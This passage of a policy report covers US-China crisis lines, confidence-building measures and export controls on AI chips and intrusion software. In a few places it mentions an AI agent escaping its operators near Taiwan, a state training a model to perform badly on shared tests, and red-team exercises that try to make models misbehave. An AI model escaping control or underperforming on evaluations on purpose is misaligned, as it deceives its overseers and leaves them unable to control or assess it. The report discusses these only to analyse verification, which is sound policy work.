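Relations had meanwhile become more difficult. At the end of November, after tightening limits on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips, the United States warned American companies of growing risks in China, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The leaders still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship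 could support.

### Bolder conduct

Making crises safer could encourage governments to start more of them. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder similarly argued that two countries may be more willing to fight a small war if both are confident it will not become a nuclear war. Likewise, a commander who expects to be able to explain away an accident might let AI agents operate closer to a rival's networks.

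A crisis line could encourage leaders to provoke more crises, and whether this cancels the benefit depends on how many more. Suppose the line halves the chance that any one crisis leads to war. If leaders then provoke 50 per cent more crises, the total risk still falls by about a quarter, since 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.75. The number of crises would have to double to cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured either effect, but leaders have many other reasons to avoid a crisis, so a doubling seems unlikely.

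The objection is stronger for measures that protect a state from the consequences of its own recklessness. Better protection for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) does not help a state that breaks into another state's NC3, but a notification channel might, because the intruder could use it to call any intrusion an accident. The two governments could limit this by agreeing that a notice does not excuse the incident, and that a government reporting repeated accidents of the same kind should explain what it has changed.

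### False messages and silence

A government can also lie over a crisis line. When President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader. An attacker could similarly delay a victim's response by falsely claiming that an AI agent had escaped by accident, while the attack continued.

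The victim can test whether an intrusion was an accident by asking for help that an attacker would be more reluctant to give than an honest government. If it was an accident, the sender should be willing to shut down the agent, identify the servers it uses and explain how to remove it. An attacker would lose its access by doing so. The test can fail, because an attacker could give up one agent and keep another hidden, and an honest government might hesitate to reveal how a valuable system works. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects such sensitive information.

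Silence is harder to deal with because it could mean that a government is hiding an attack, that it knows nothing, or that its officials are waiting for permission to speak. Standard formats might help in the last case. Leaders could authorise duty officers in advance to confirm, without admitting anything, that they had received a message and were investigating. In the scenario near Taiwan, an American officer could send that reply within minutes, even if the company that had lost control of the agent had not yet noticed.

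## Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are meant to show rivals that an activity is not a threat. Most CBMs routinely supply information before anything alarming happens, whereas crisis lines mostly carry explanations afterwards. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) notes that CBMs do not address the root causes of conflict and need not limit the technology a state develops.

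### What a hostile state would rather hide

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is informative when a state with hostile plans would put itself at a disadvantage by sharing the information or would find it difficult to fake. For example, a neighbour learns nothing when a general says his tanks are only on exercise, because he could say the same if he were preparing a surprise attack. But a general preparing an attack would be much less willing to let foreign officers walk among the tanks, where they might notice live ammunition, field hospitals and more fuel than an exercise needs.

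Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival's exercise hides an attack. It expects a peaceful rival to admit observers nine times out of ten and a hostile one to do so only once in ten. If the rival admits them, the government's estimate falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1 per cent. If the rival refuses, it rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent. But if a hostile rival could hide its preparations from observers and would also admit them nine times out of ten, an invitation would leave the estimate at 10 per cent.

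A CBM also adds little if the other government already has the information. The United States can count tanks in a field by satellite, so it learns little from a Russian declaration of their number, but Austria or Moldova may learn a good deal.

The American and Chinese governments need to interpret an act in the same way. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Agreeing in advance on which acts count as reassuring makes such a misreading less likely.

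### Exchanging data

The most detailed set of CBMs is the Vienna Document, which applies to all 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It grew out of the Cold War fear that one alliance would use a large exercise as cover for an attack. According to the OSCE, the aim was to provide early warning and openness about unusual activity, rather than to limit where states could keep their forces. States adopted the first version in 1990 and the current one in 2011.

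Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), each government tells the others by mid-December every year the location, strength and main weapons of its army and air force units for the coming year. The exchange covers Russia only as far east as the Urals and excludes American and Canadian territory. Other states can visit a unit to check the declared figures, so a government that gave false figures would also have to hide soldiers and tanks.

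In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing this information, as War on the Rocks recounts. Governments with good satellites could make up for much of the loss, but smaller states had fewer substitutes. Anyone who visited a Russian unit would no longer have a current declaration to check it against.

The OSCE's cyber measures are much less demanding. Its members, including Russia and Ukraine, adopted eleven voluntary measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. They share their views of cyber threats, describe their national policies and name officials for others to contact after an incident, but they do not describe their cyber weapons.

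Exchanging points of contact reveals little about a state's intentions, because a state planning a cyberattack can name a contact as easily as any other state can. It does tell a government whom to call when it discovers an intrusion. Russia and Ukraine both accepted the OSCE's first set of cyber confidence-building measures in 2013, but the measures did not prevent the attack on Ukraine's power grid two years later.

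The UN opened a global directory of contact points in May 2024, and more than 100 states have named diplomatic or technical contacts. UN staff send test messages to check whether anyone answers. A reply shows that the address works, but the official who replies may have no authority to explain a real attack.

### Advance notice

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 introduced advance notice of large military exercises in Europe, and later agreements lowered the thresholds for notice and added inspections. The table gives the main troop thresholds, but the later agreements also set thresholds for tanks and other heavy weapons.

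| Agreement | Notice | Exercises that require notice | Foreign observers | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days | More than 25,000 troops | At the host's discretion | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days | 13,000 troops or more | Required from 17,000 troops | Up to three a year in each country |
| Vienna, 2011 | 42 days | 9,000 troops or more | Required from 13,000 troops | Up to three a year in each country, plus visits to check declared units |

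Requiring six weeks' notice makes surprise harder because an attacker who gives it leaves the victim time to prepare, and troops who appear without it draw attention immediately. But if commanders order an exercise without warning their own troops, the state has to announce it only when it begins. On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops in western Russia, just as Russian forces were taking over Crimea.

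States can also count troops in a way that keeps them below a threshold. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required observers. Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. Russia could treat simultaneous activities in different places as separate exercises, and the Vienna Document gives no one the authority to overrule such a count.

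Péczeli considers missile launches fairly harmless in peacetime, but in a crisis a rival that saw preparations for a test or space launch could think an attack was coming and strike first. Launches therefore need advance notice, which should specify the launch site, direction and time. A government could announce a test to conceal an attack, but rivals would quickly notice if the missile left the declared path.

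The 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Russia said it would continue to give this notice after it suspended New START in 2023. In November 2024 it also warned the United States about 30 minutes before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the Kremlin said it was not obliged to do so for a missile of that range. The warning did not protect Dnipro, but it reduced the danger that American officers would mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

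Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment adopted in 2002, more than 140 states promise to announce ballistic missile and space launches in advance and to publish a yearly outline of their programmes. Most of these states have no long-range missiles, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. Compliance was poor at first, even among the largest members. The United States did not send launch notices until 2010, and Russia suspended its own in protest in 2008.

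China sometimes gives notice of missile launches even though it does not belong to the Code. It informed the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but Japan said it had received no notice from the Chinese military. A state that chooses whom to warn each time gives less reassurance than one that follows a fixed rule, because other states cannot tell whether the absence of a warning means anything.

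A notice also has to reach the people who watch the radars. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine, and their alert activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they worked out that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin later agreed to open a joint warning centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would compare launch data, but it never opened.

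Launch notification agreements can also leave out weapons that later cause an incident. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired one that landed in Pakistan. India publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later.

### Observers and inspectors

Advance notice is more credible when other states can check what it describes. The Stockholm agreement gave participating states a right to inspect that the host could not refuse, and American officers first used it in August 1987 to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Under the current rules, up to four inspectors can enter a country within 36 hours of a request and inspect a specified area for 48 hours, except for certain sensitive sites.

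No state has to accept more than three of these inspections a year. Western governments have often used up Russia's quota early in the year, before the large exercises that Russia usually holds in late summer. A government that expects no more inspections can make military preparations with less fear of discovery, which weakens the signal inspections are meant to give.

In March 2014, Ukraine used a provision for voluntary visits to invite military observers, and 30 states sent them. Armed men turned the observers back at the approaches to Crimea. They could not count the forces inside, but the refusal to admit them undermined Moscow's claim that local volunteers were in charge.

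Governments have tried for years to update the Vienna Document. *The Future of the Vienna Document*, a Russian study (Shakirov, 2019), suggests discussing drones as an alternative to crewed aircraft for observing exercises, and proposes rules for the phones and satellite navigation equipment that inspectors carry. Inspectors can use a navigation receiver to prove where they saw a tank, but the host may worry that they will also record the coordinates of other sites.

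### Measuring an interceptor's speed

Péczeli applies the same principle to American missile defences in Europe. The United States has placed SM-3 interceptors in Romania and Poland, officially to stop missiles from states such as Iran. Russia fears that they could also intercept its intercontinental missiles bound for America and so weaken its ability to retaliate. Péczeli proposes that the United States invite Russian observers to flight tests of the Block IB and Block IIA versions and let them use their own instruments to measure the burnout speed, which is the interceptor's speed when its last rocket motor stops.

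Measuring the burnout speed of the interceptors in Europe could settle whether they threaten Russian missiles flying past them, because an interceptor in Poland would have to reach a missile's path before the missile had passed. Suppose, for illustration, that the path came within 1,000 kilometres of the base, the missile reached that point five minutes after launch, and the defenders needed half of that time to detect it and fire. The interceptor would have 150 seconds left and would need to average nearly 6.7 kilometres per second to arrive in time. Public estimates put the burnout speed of the Block IIA at about 4.5 kilometres per second and that of the Block IB at about 3, so in 150 seconds they could cover at most 675 and 450 kilometres respectively.

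Russia would use its own instruments, so it would not have to trust American figures. But the United States could make an interceptor seem slower by loading less fuel or adding weight. Observers could guard against this by picking a missile at random from the stockpile, then weighing and measuring it before the flight. The United States might object that this would reveal too much about how to evade its defences.

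Even a credible measurement would address only the fear about these interceptors at these bases. In November 2020 an American ship near Hawaii used a Block IIA to destroy a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. Because the ship was close to the territory it was defending, the interceptor did not have to catch the target from the side or from behind. Russia also worries that the launchers in Romania and Poland could fire cruise missiles, which a speed test cannot rule out. The Obama administration made Russia a similar offer to observe a test in 2011, but Moscow wanted a legally binding guarantee, probably because a later president could deploy a faster interceptor. Péczeli concedes that her proposal would leave some Russian concerns unresolved and hopes it would lead to further measures.

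### Rules for encounters

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly followed and blocked one another, and sometimes collided. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement requires them to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and avoid simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other country's ships. The agreement is legally binding, but it works as a confidence-building measure because it helps captains interpret what they see. If ships do not aim their weapons in ordinary encounters, a captain can treat it as a warning when one does.

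American and Soviet naval officers met every year, usually without publicity, to review recent incidents. Collisions became less common, and the Soviet Union and then Russia signed similar agreements with about a dozen other countries. The US-Soviet agreement applied only on the high seas, so it did not settle disputes about where ships could go. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea. Moscow said the Americans had entered its territorial waters, while Washington claimed a right of passage.

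Uncrewed aircraft have exposed another gap, because the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement defines aircraft as "manned". In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. According to the United States, one then hit the drone's propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in the sea. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that the Russian pilots' actions would have broken the agreement if the aircraft had been crewed.

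The United States and China have held regular naval safety talks under a 1998 agreement and accepted non-binding rules for encounters in 2014. The results have been poor. In 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. This is partly because the two countries disagree about where the rules apply. According to War on the Rocks, China may regard an encounter in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea as happening in its own air or sea space, whereas the United States considers the area international. A Chinese pilot may therefore see an American pilot as trespassing even if the American follows every rule of safe flying.

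### Measures for AI

Proposals for CBMs on military AI have multiplied since Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made an early case for them in a 2021 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) collected ideas from a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, organised. Besides crisis lines, participants suggested sharing incidents, test results and data sets, publishing documentation for models, labelling AI-generated content, and holding joint exercises, including some in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

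Shoker and colleagues see an opportunity for confidence-building because research that makes models safer differs from research that makes them more capable. A company can explain how it tests whether a model will help someone build a weapon without revealing how it trained the model. Rivals could therefore exchange some safety methods without giving up an advantage, although a test for dangerous abilities may also show a rival which abilities to look for.

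*Strengthening the OSCE's Role in Strategic Stability* (Favaro, 2022) proposes extending the Vienna Document to autonomous weapons. States would voluntarily describe what a system can target, how it decides to engage and whether a person can override it. Favaro compares this to a nutrition label. For nuclear forces, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), sponsored by the US State Department, stresses that governments need to work with the companies that develop advanced AI.

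| Measure | What a rival could learn | How a hostile state could mislead it | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents | That an alarming event was an accident | Report minor incidents and hide serious ones | The United States and China have agreed on a channel but have not announced its opening |
| Sharing test results | What a model can do and how well its safeguards work | Test a weaker model, or train one to do badly | Companies publish results; Washington wants to exchange testing methods with Beijing |
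| Documenting models | A model's intended uses and known faults | Leave out military versions | Companies publish documents on many commercial models |
| Marking autonomous vehicles | Whether a person or software is steering | Use false marks or remove them | No known agreement between rival armed forces |
| An autonomous incidents agreement | How uncrewed craft should behave near others | Follow the rules until an attack | Proposed only |

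Most of what companies have published was for customers, researchers and regulators. It may reassure a foreign government about a commercial chatbot, but it reveals little about software an army has adapted to choose targets.

Test results can mislead in the same way as the interceptor's speed, because a state that wants to seem less capable can deliberately perform poorly. Observers can weigh a missile and compare it with others in the stockpile, but they have no similar way to confirm that the model they tested is the one an army uses, and its owner could change it the next day. Letting observers choose the questions would make faking harder but would not show which version the army had deployed.

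Incident reports can be more revealing about a government's intent, depending on when it sends them. A report about an AI agent that the victim has not yet noticed suggests an accident, because an attacker would be unlikely to disclose it. A report sent after the victim has found the agent is less convincing, because an attacker would by then have little to lose by calling it an accident.

Marking autonomous vehicles would help an officer when a small boat approaches and ignores his signals. If he knows that nobody is aboard, he can consider a software fault as well as defiance. But he would also know that he could seize or sink the boat without hurting anyone. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an uncrewed American underwater glider in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. Some navies might prefer that rivals not know whether anyone is on board.

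An autonomous incidents agreement seems more promising. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes one modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, with a forum where states would share information about their use of military systems that rely on machine learning. States could see whether a drone had flown in front of an aircraft or come too close to a ship without inspecting its software. The agreement could cover a craft's conduct whether a person or a computer controlled it, so the parties would not have to agree on a definition of autonomy. CNAS (2024) likewise favours verifiable measures based on existing sea and air safety rules, but acknowledges that successful CBMs have been rare.

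### Why AI is harder than the Cold War cases

In a November 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Erica Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance on the US-China AI talks. She considers the planned dialogue and incident channel confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they neither limit AI nor provide for verification or enforcement. They could be both under Schelling and Halperin's wider definition of arms control. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also warns against treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits on AI models.

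Lonergan sees some grounds for optimism in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on CBMs despite their rivalry. But she thinks AI is poorly suited to negotiated limits. It is dual-use, limits on it are hard to verify, and states hesitate to accept any constraint because they do not know how much military advantage it will bring.

The same uncertainty makes CBMs harder, even though a CBM need not limit anything. A Soviet general knew roughly what an observer would learn from a tank regiment, and that information stayed valid for years. A government that opens an AI system to outsiders cannot be sure what they will learn, and the information may be out of date within months. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a threat to its regime and ruling party as well as a military risk. Beijing may therefore treat a report about a chatbot that spread forbidden political views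 as a state secret, even if the same fault could affect a military system.

Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, doubt that either the American or the Chinese government has the information it would need to share, because private companies develop most frontier AI. The main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and has no equivalent agency. If officials cannot check a company's account of an accident, they can only pass it on to the rival government unverified.

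Xiao argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that any CBMs between China and the United States on AI will require efforts to move beyond the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. The two need not trust each other first, since the European measures of 1975 started without such trust. Xiao's argument does suggest beginning with information that exposes few weaknesses. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the naval safety talks of 1998 as a model. They conclude that the two countries can keep such talks going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both see some value in them. Even so, China cancelled a round of the naval talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume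 until April 2024.

### When a state stops complying

CBMs tend to fail when states need them most. An inspection quota will not stop a government that has decided on war, and one that is merely angry can cancel a meeting without legal penalty. Puscas also lists selective implementation and deception among the common problems, and Lonergan warns that negotiating CBMs can become an end in itself. In February 2022 Russia and Belarus presented the movement of Russian troops into Belarus as an exercise due to end on 20 February. The troops stayed, and four days later some of them invaded Ukraine. The Vienna Document was meant to make this kind of attack harder.

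Lonergan replies that CBMs are unlikely to deter aggression, but that a departure from the expected behaviour can give early warning. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the Russian build-up within 48 hours. Russia did not provide one, and invaded 13 days after the request. Governments without access to American intelligence could see from this that Moscow would not give even a routine account of its forces.

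The warning was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because Russia had also failed to explain a build-up in April 2021 and then withdrew some of the troops. A state's silence before a war is less informative if it often ignores the rules in peacetime. In the earlier example, a refusal raised the estimated chance of an attack from 10 to 50 per cent because peaceful states refused only once in ten times. If they refused half the time, a refusal would raise it only to about 17 per cent.

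Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the decision gave no warning of that attack. Russia still gave notice of the Oreshnik launch during the war, when relations with Washington were very poor. Both governments wanted to avoid a mistaken nuclear alarm, and the officers who passed on the message had exchanged thousands of similar ones before.

No comparable routine exists for military AI, so neither China nor the United States can learn anything from the other's silence. If they exchanged incident reports every month, a missed report would be a reason to ask questions.

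## Export controls

Export controls apply to the companies that might supply a rival, so they do not need the rival's agreement, whereas confidence-building measures depend on what a government is willing to show a rival. Most of the disputed items are dual-use, so licensing officials have to judge what each buyer will do with them.

### National laws and supplier groups

National law binds exporters. An American company that ships a listed chip without a licence can be fined, and its managers can go to prison. In the European Union, a common regulation lists the controlled items and each country's authorities grant the licences.

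One country's export controls achieve little if a buyer can get the same item from another country, so supplier states coordinate their control lists in four informal groups. Membership creates no obligations between states under international law.

| Group | Began | What its members control | Members | Russia or China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, reactors and related equipment | 48 states | Both |
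| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the EU | Neither |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | 35 states | Russia |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including electronics and software | 42 states | Russia |

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, legally requires every state to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, although it does not require states to use the groups' lists. No such duty exists for AI chips or hacking tools.

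The Wassenaar Arrangement matters most for AI and cyber operations because its lists include computers and software. It replaced COCOM, a committee of 17 mostly Western states that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War and closed in March 1994. Russia was a founding member of the new group. According to its *Basic Documents* (2015), the Arrangement "is not directed against any state or group of states", and each member applies the lists at its own discretion.

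### How Wassenaar handles one item

Suppose Germany wants to control exports of a new infrared camera that carmakers use but that could also guide missiles at night. German officials propose an entry that describes the camera by features an exporter can measure, such as the number of pixels in its sensor. Technical experts from the member states discuss the proposal during the year. The annual plenary meeting, usually in December, can adopt the proposal only if no member objects.

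Each member then has to add the entry to its own law. In the EU, the European Commission updates the common list, and the Parliament and the Council have two months to object. Other members follow their own timetables, so for a while the camera may need a licence in Japan but not in Turkey.

A French manufacturer now applies to sell 200 of the cameras to a company in a country outside the group. French officials investigate the buyer, suspect that the cameras will go to the army, and refuse. If the camera is on Wassenaar's shorter Sensitive List, France should tell the other members within 30 days, or 60 at the latest. Its notice gives the buyer, the quantity, the stated use and the reason for refusing. For items that are only on the main list, members send a summary of their refusals twice a year.

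The buyer may then try an Italian manufacturer, and Italy is free to approve the sale. If the camera is on the Sensitive List and the sale is essentially identical to one that France refused in the past three years, Italy must tell the other members, but it has up to 60 days after granting the licence to do so. The Australia Group is stricter, since its members agree to consult the government that refused a sale before approving the same one. Wassenaar members keep their notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often one member sells what another has refused.

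### Whether export controls are arms control

Arms control involves cooperation or restraint between rivals, and many export controls seem to involve neither. When the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the change would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China had not agreed to the limits, and the United States accepted none on its own chips.

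A measure that slows a rival's weapons programme is not necessarily arms control. Like export controls, sabotage can delay a programme without the owner's consent. Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme this way, but few people would call it arms control.

The case for treating export controls as informal arms control is that suppliers limit their own exports. The United States and the Soviet Union both attended the first meetings of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Either could have used sales of nuclear equipment to win allies. Each accepted limits on its exports on the understanding that the other would do the same, and both expected that fewer nuclear-armed states would reduce the danger of nuclear war. The buyers had not consented to these limits, but the suppliers had agreed to them among themselves.

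Export restraint can slow the spread of a technology, as a dispute over rocket engines shows. In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen and the knowledge needed to build them. The United States said the sale would break the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime and imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver engines but withhold the know-how, and gained access to the American market for satellite launches. India did not put a satellite into orbit with its own hydrogen engine until January 2014.

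The delay probably did little for security. Liquid hydrogen has to stay extremely cold, so it is a poor fuel for missiles that must be ready to launch at any moment, and India built its long-range missiles with solid fuel instead. But Russia, a former enemy of the United States, had given up part of a sale in return for something, an exchange much closer to arms control than the chip rules are.

Some export controls are meant to keep a technology from spreading to many states, and they succeed if few new states acquire it. Others are meant to hold back one competitor. The government imposing them keeps developing the technology it denies to others, and it succeeds if its own lead grows. Péczeli observes that suppliers concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism after the Cold War, but that since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, governments have increasingly used export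 controls to limit an adversary's access to new technology.

The nuclear suppliers' rules count as arms control under the definition used by Schelling and Halperin, but COCOM's did not. The American chip controls don't count either, unless Washington trades them for something, for example by offering China more chips in return for verifiable limits on military AI. Péczeli describes a strategy in which the United States and its allies first build a lasting lead and then propose arms control from a position of strength, but she doubts that American voters would support gaining an advantage only to negotiate it away.

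### Russia's seat in Wassenaar

Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia can block any addition to the control lists, including one meant to keep technology from Russia. In January 2024, the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked entries for several emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The other members cannot easily remove Russia because Wassenaar's founding document has no expulsion procedure. Russia has also held up the admission of new members, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

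Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agree on less sensitive matters. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to the entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic materials, but none on advanced chips. China is not a member, but it benefits when Russia blocks an entry on chips, because members then have no common rule against selling those chips to Chinese buyers.

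Russia's membership also distorts the exchange of information. Members notify one another only about sales or refused sales to countries outside the group. A Western government that refuses to sell a sensor to Russia therefore has no duty to report it, but Russia is entitled to see the notices about Western refusals to non-members.

Other members have begun to act without Russia. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a growing number of states and the EU have adopted controls that Wassenaar members discussed but Russia vetoed. The EU added its own entries on quantum computers and very powerful chips in 2025 and extended the chip controls to less powerful data-centre chips on 20 November 2026. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, reports that American and European officials have considered a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia.

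A group without Russia could add items to its control lists faster, but it would also look more like COCOM and give Russia less reason to apply the common lists to its own exports. Péczeli therefore wants governments to weigh efforts to contain Russia and China against keeping the existing groups working, because those groups still help prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

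### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

Wassenaar's best-known attempt to control cyber tools began as a response to human rights abuses. Campaigners had accused European companies of selling surveillance equipment to repressive governments, and human rights groups sued a French company over equipment supplied to Libya. In 2013, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts, Britain and France negotiated two new entries, one for systems that monitor internet traffic and one for "intrusion software".

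The second entry defined intrusion software as code that evades detection or defeats a computer's defences, and that also extracts data or makes the computer run instructions from outside. It controlled the systems used to create, deliver and command such code, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the code itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop would then have been an exporter.

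Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes short code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the code and an explanation to the program's maker. The explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the maker was in another country, the researcher might have to wait weeks for a licence while criminals could use the same flaw. Companies could face the same delay when staff in different countries worked together to stop an attack.

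The United States proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received what WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) calls a deluge of public comments. Many said the wording was so broad that it would discourage defensive research and harm American security. Some of this harm was already visible in Japan. Hewlett-Packard found the country's licensing rules too complicated and withdrew in 2015 from a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrated flaws in mobile phones.

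The United States paused its rule and returned to the Wassenaar talks. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who took part in them, wrote in The Hill that every other member had by then added the 2013 entries to national law. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", as The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reports. The United States adopted a rule in 2021, with further exceptions for defensive work.

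The revision protected researchers by making the control depend on why someone shares code, because researchers and attackers can use identical code. Correcting the mistake took four years because members adopt and revise controls by consensus.

There is less evidence that the entry stopped abuses. Files that hackers stole from the Italian company Hacking Team in July 2015 showed that its customers had included Sudan's intelligence service. Italy had given the company a general export licence that spring, after the new controls took effect, and did not withdraw it until 2016. The entry allowed Italy to refuse a licence, but Italy alone decided whether to do so.

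### American chip controls since 2022

The United States controls AI chips outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, through rules written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rules apply to American chips anywhere in the world and to many foreign chips that depend on American technology. BIS has had to revise them repeatedly as companies found lawful ways around them.

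| Date | American step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set limits on computing speed and on the speed of the links between chips | Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold China the H800, which had slower links |
| October 2023 | A measure of computing power per area of chip in place of link speed, with licences for 43 countries | Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia |
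| January 2025 | Licences for chips worldwide and for some AI models | The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for China to buy the H200 and similar chips | Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, and licences for five more countries | China threatened countermeasures |

President Trump announced the H200 licences in December 2025, after meeting Xi. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applied when they passed through the United States. None of these required China to limit its military use of AI, so the licences were a trade arrangement rather than arms control.

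The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent. But Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and held back most of the imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

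Two days later, a new US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in other countries, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

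The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and a data centre would cross the limit with 758 of them. The H200 has the same score, so the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong are nearly 800 times the number that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence for the chips.

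The seller must identify the data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre will not say, the law presumes that the seller knew. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the United States sees a high risk of diversion to China.

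The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not left the country. It also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to consumers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. According to the same paper, BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers. BIS now says a 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user was Chinese.

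China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted with its rule on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said the rule departed from a consensus reached by Trump and Xi, who were due to meet in Shenzhen that week.

### What the controls have changed

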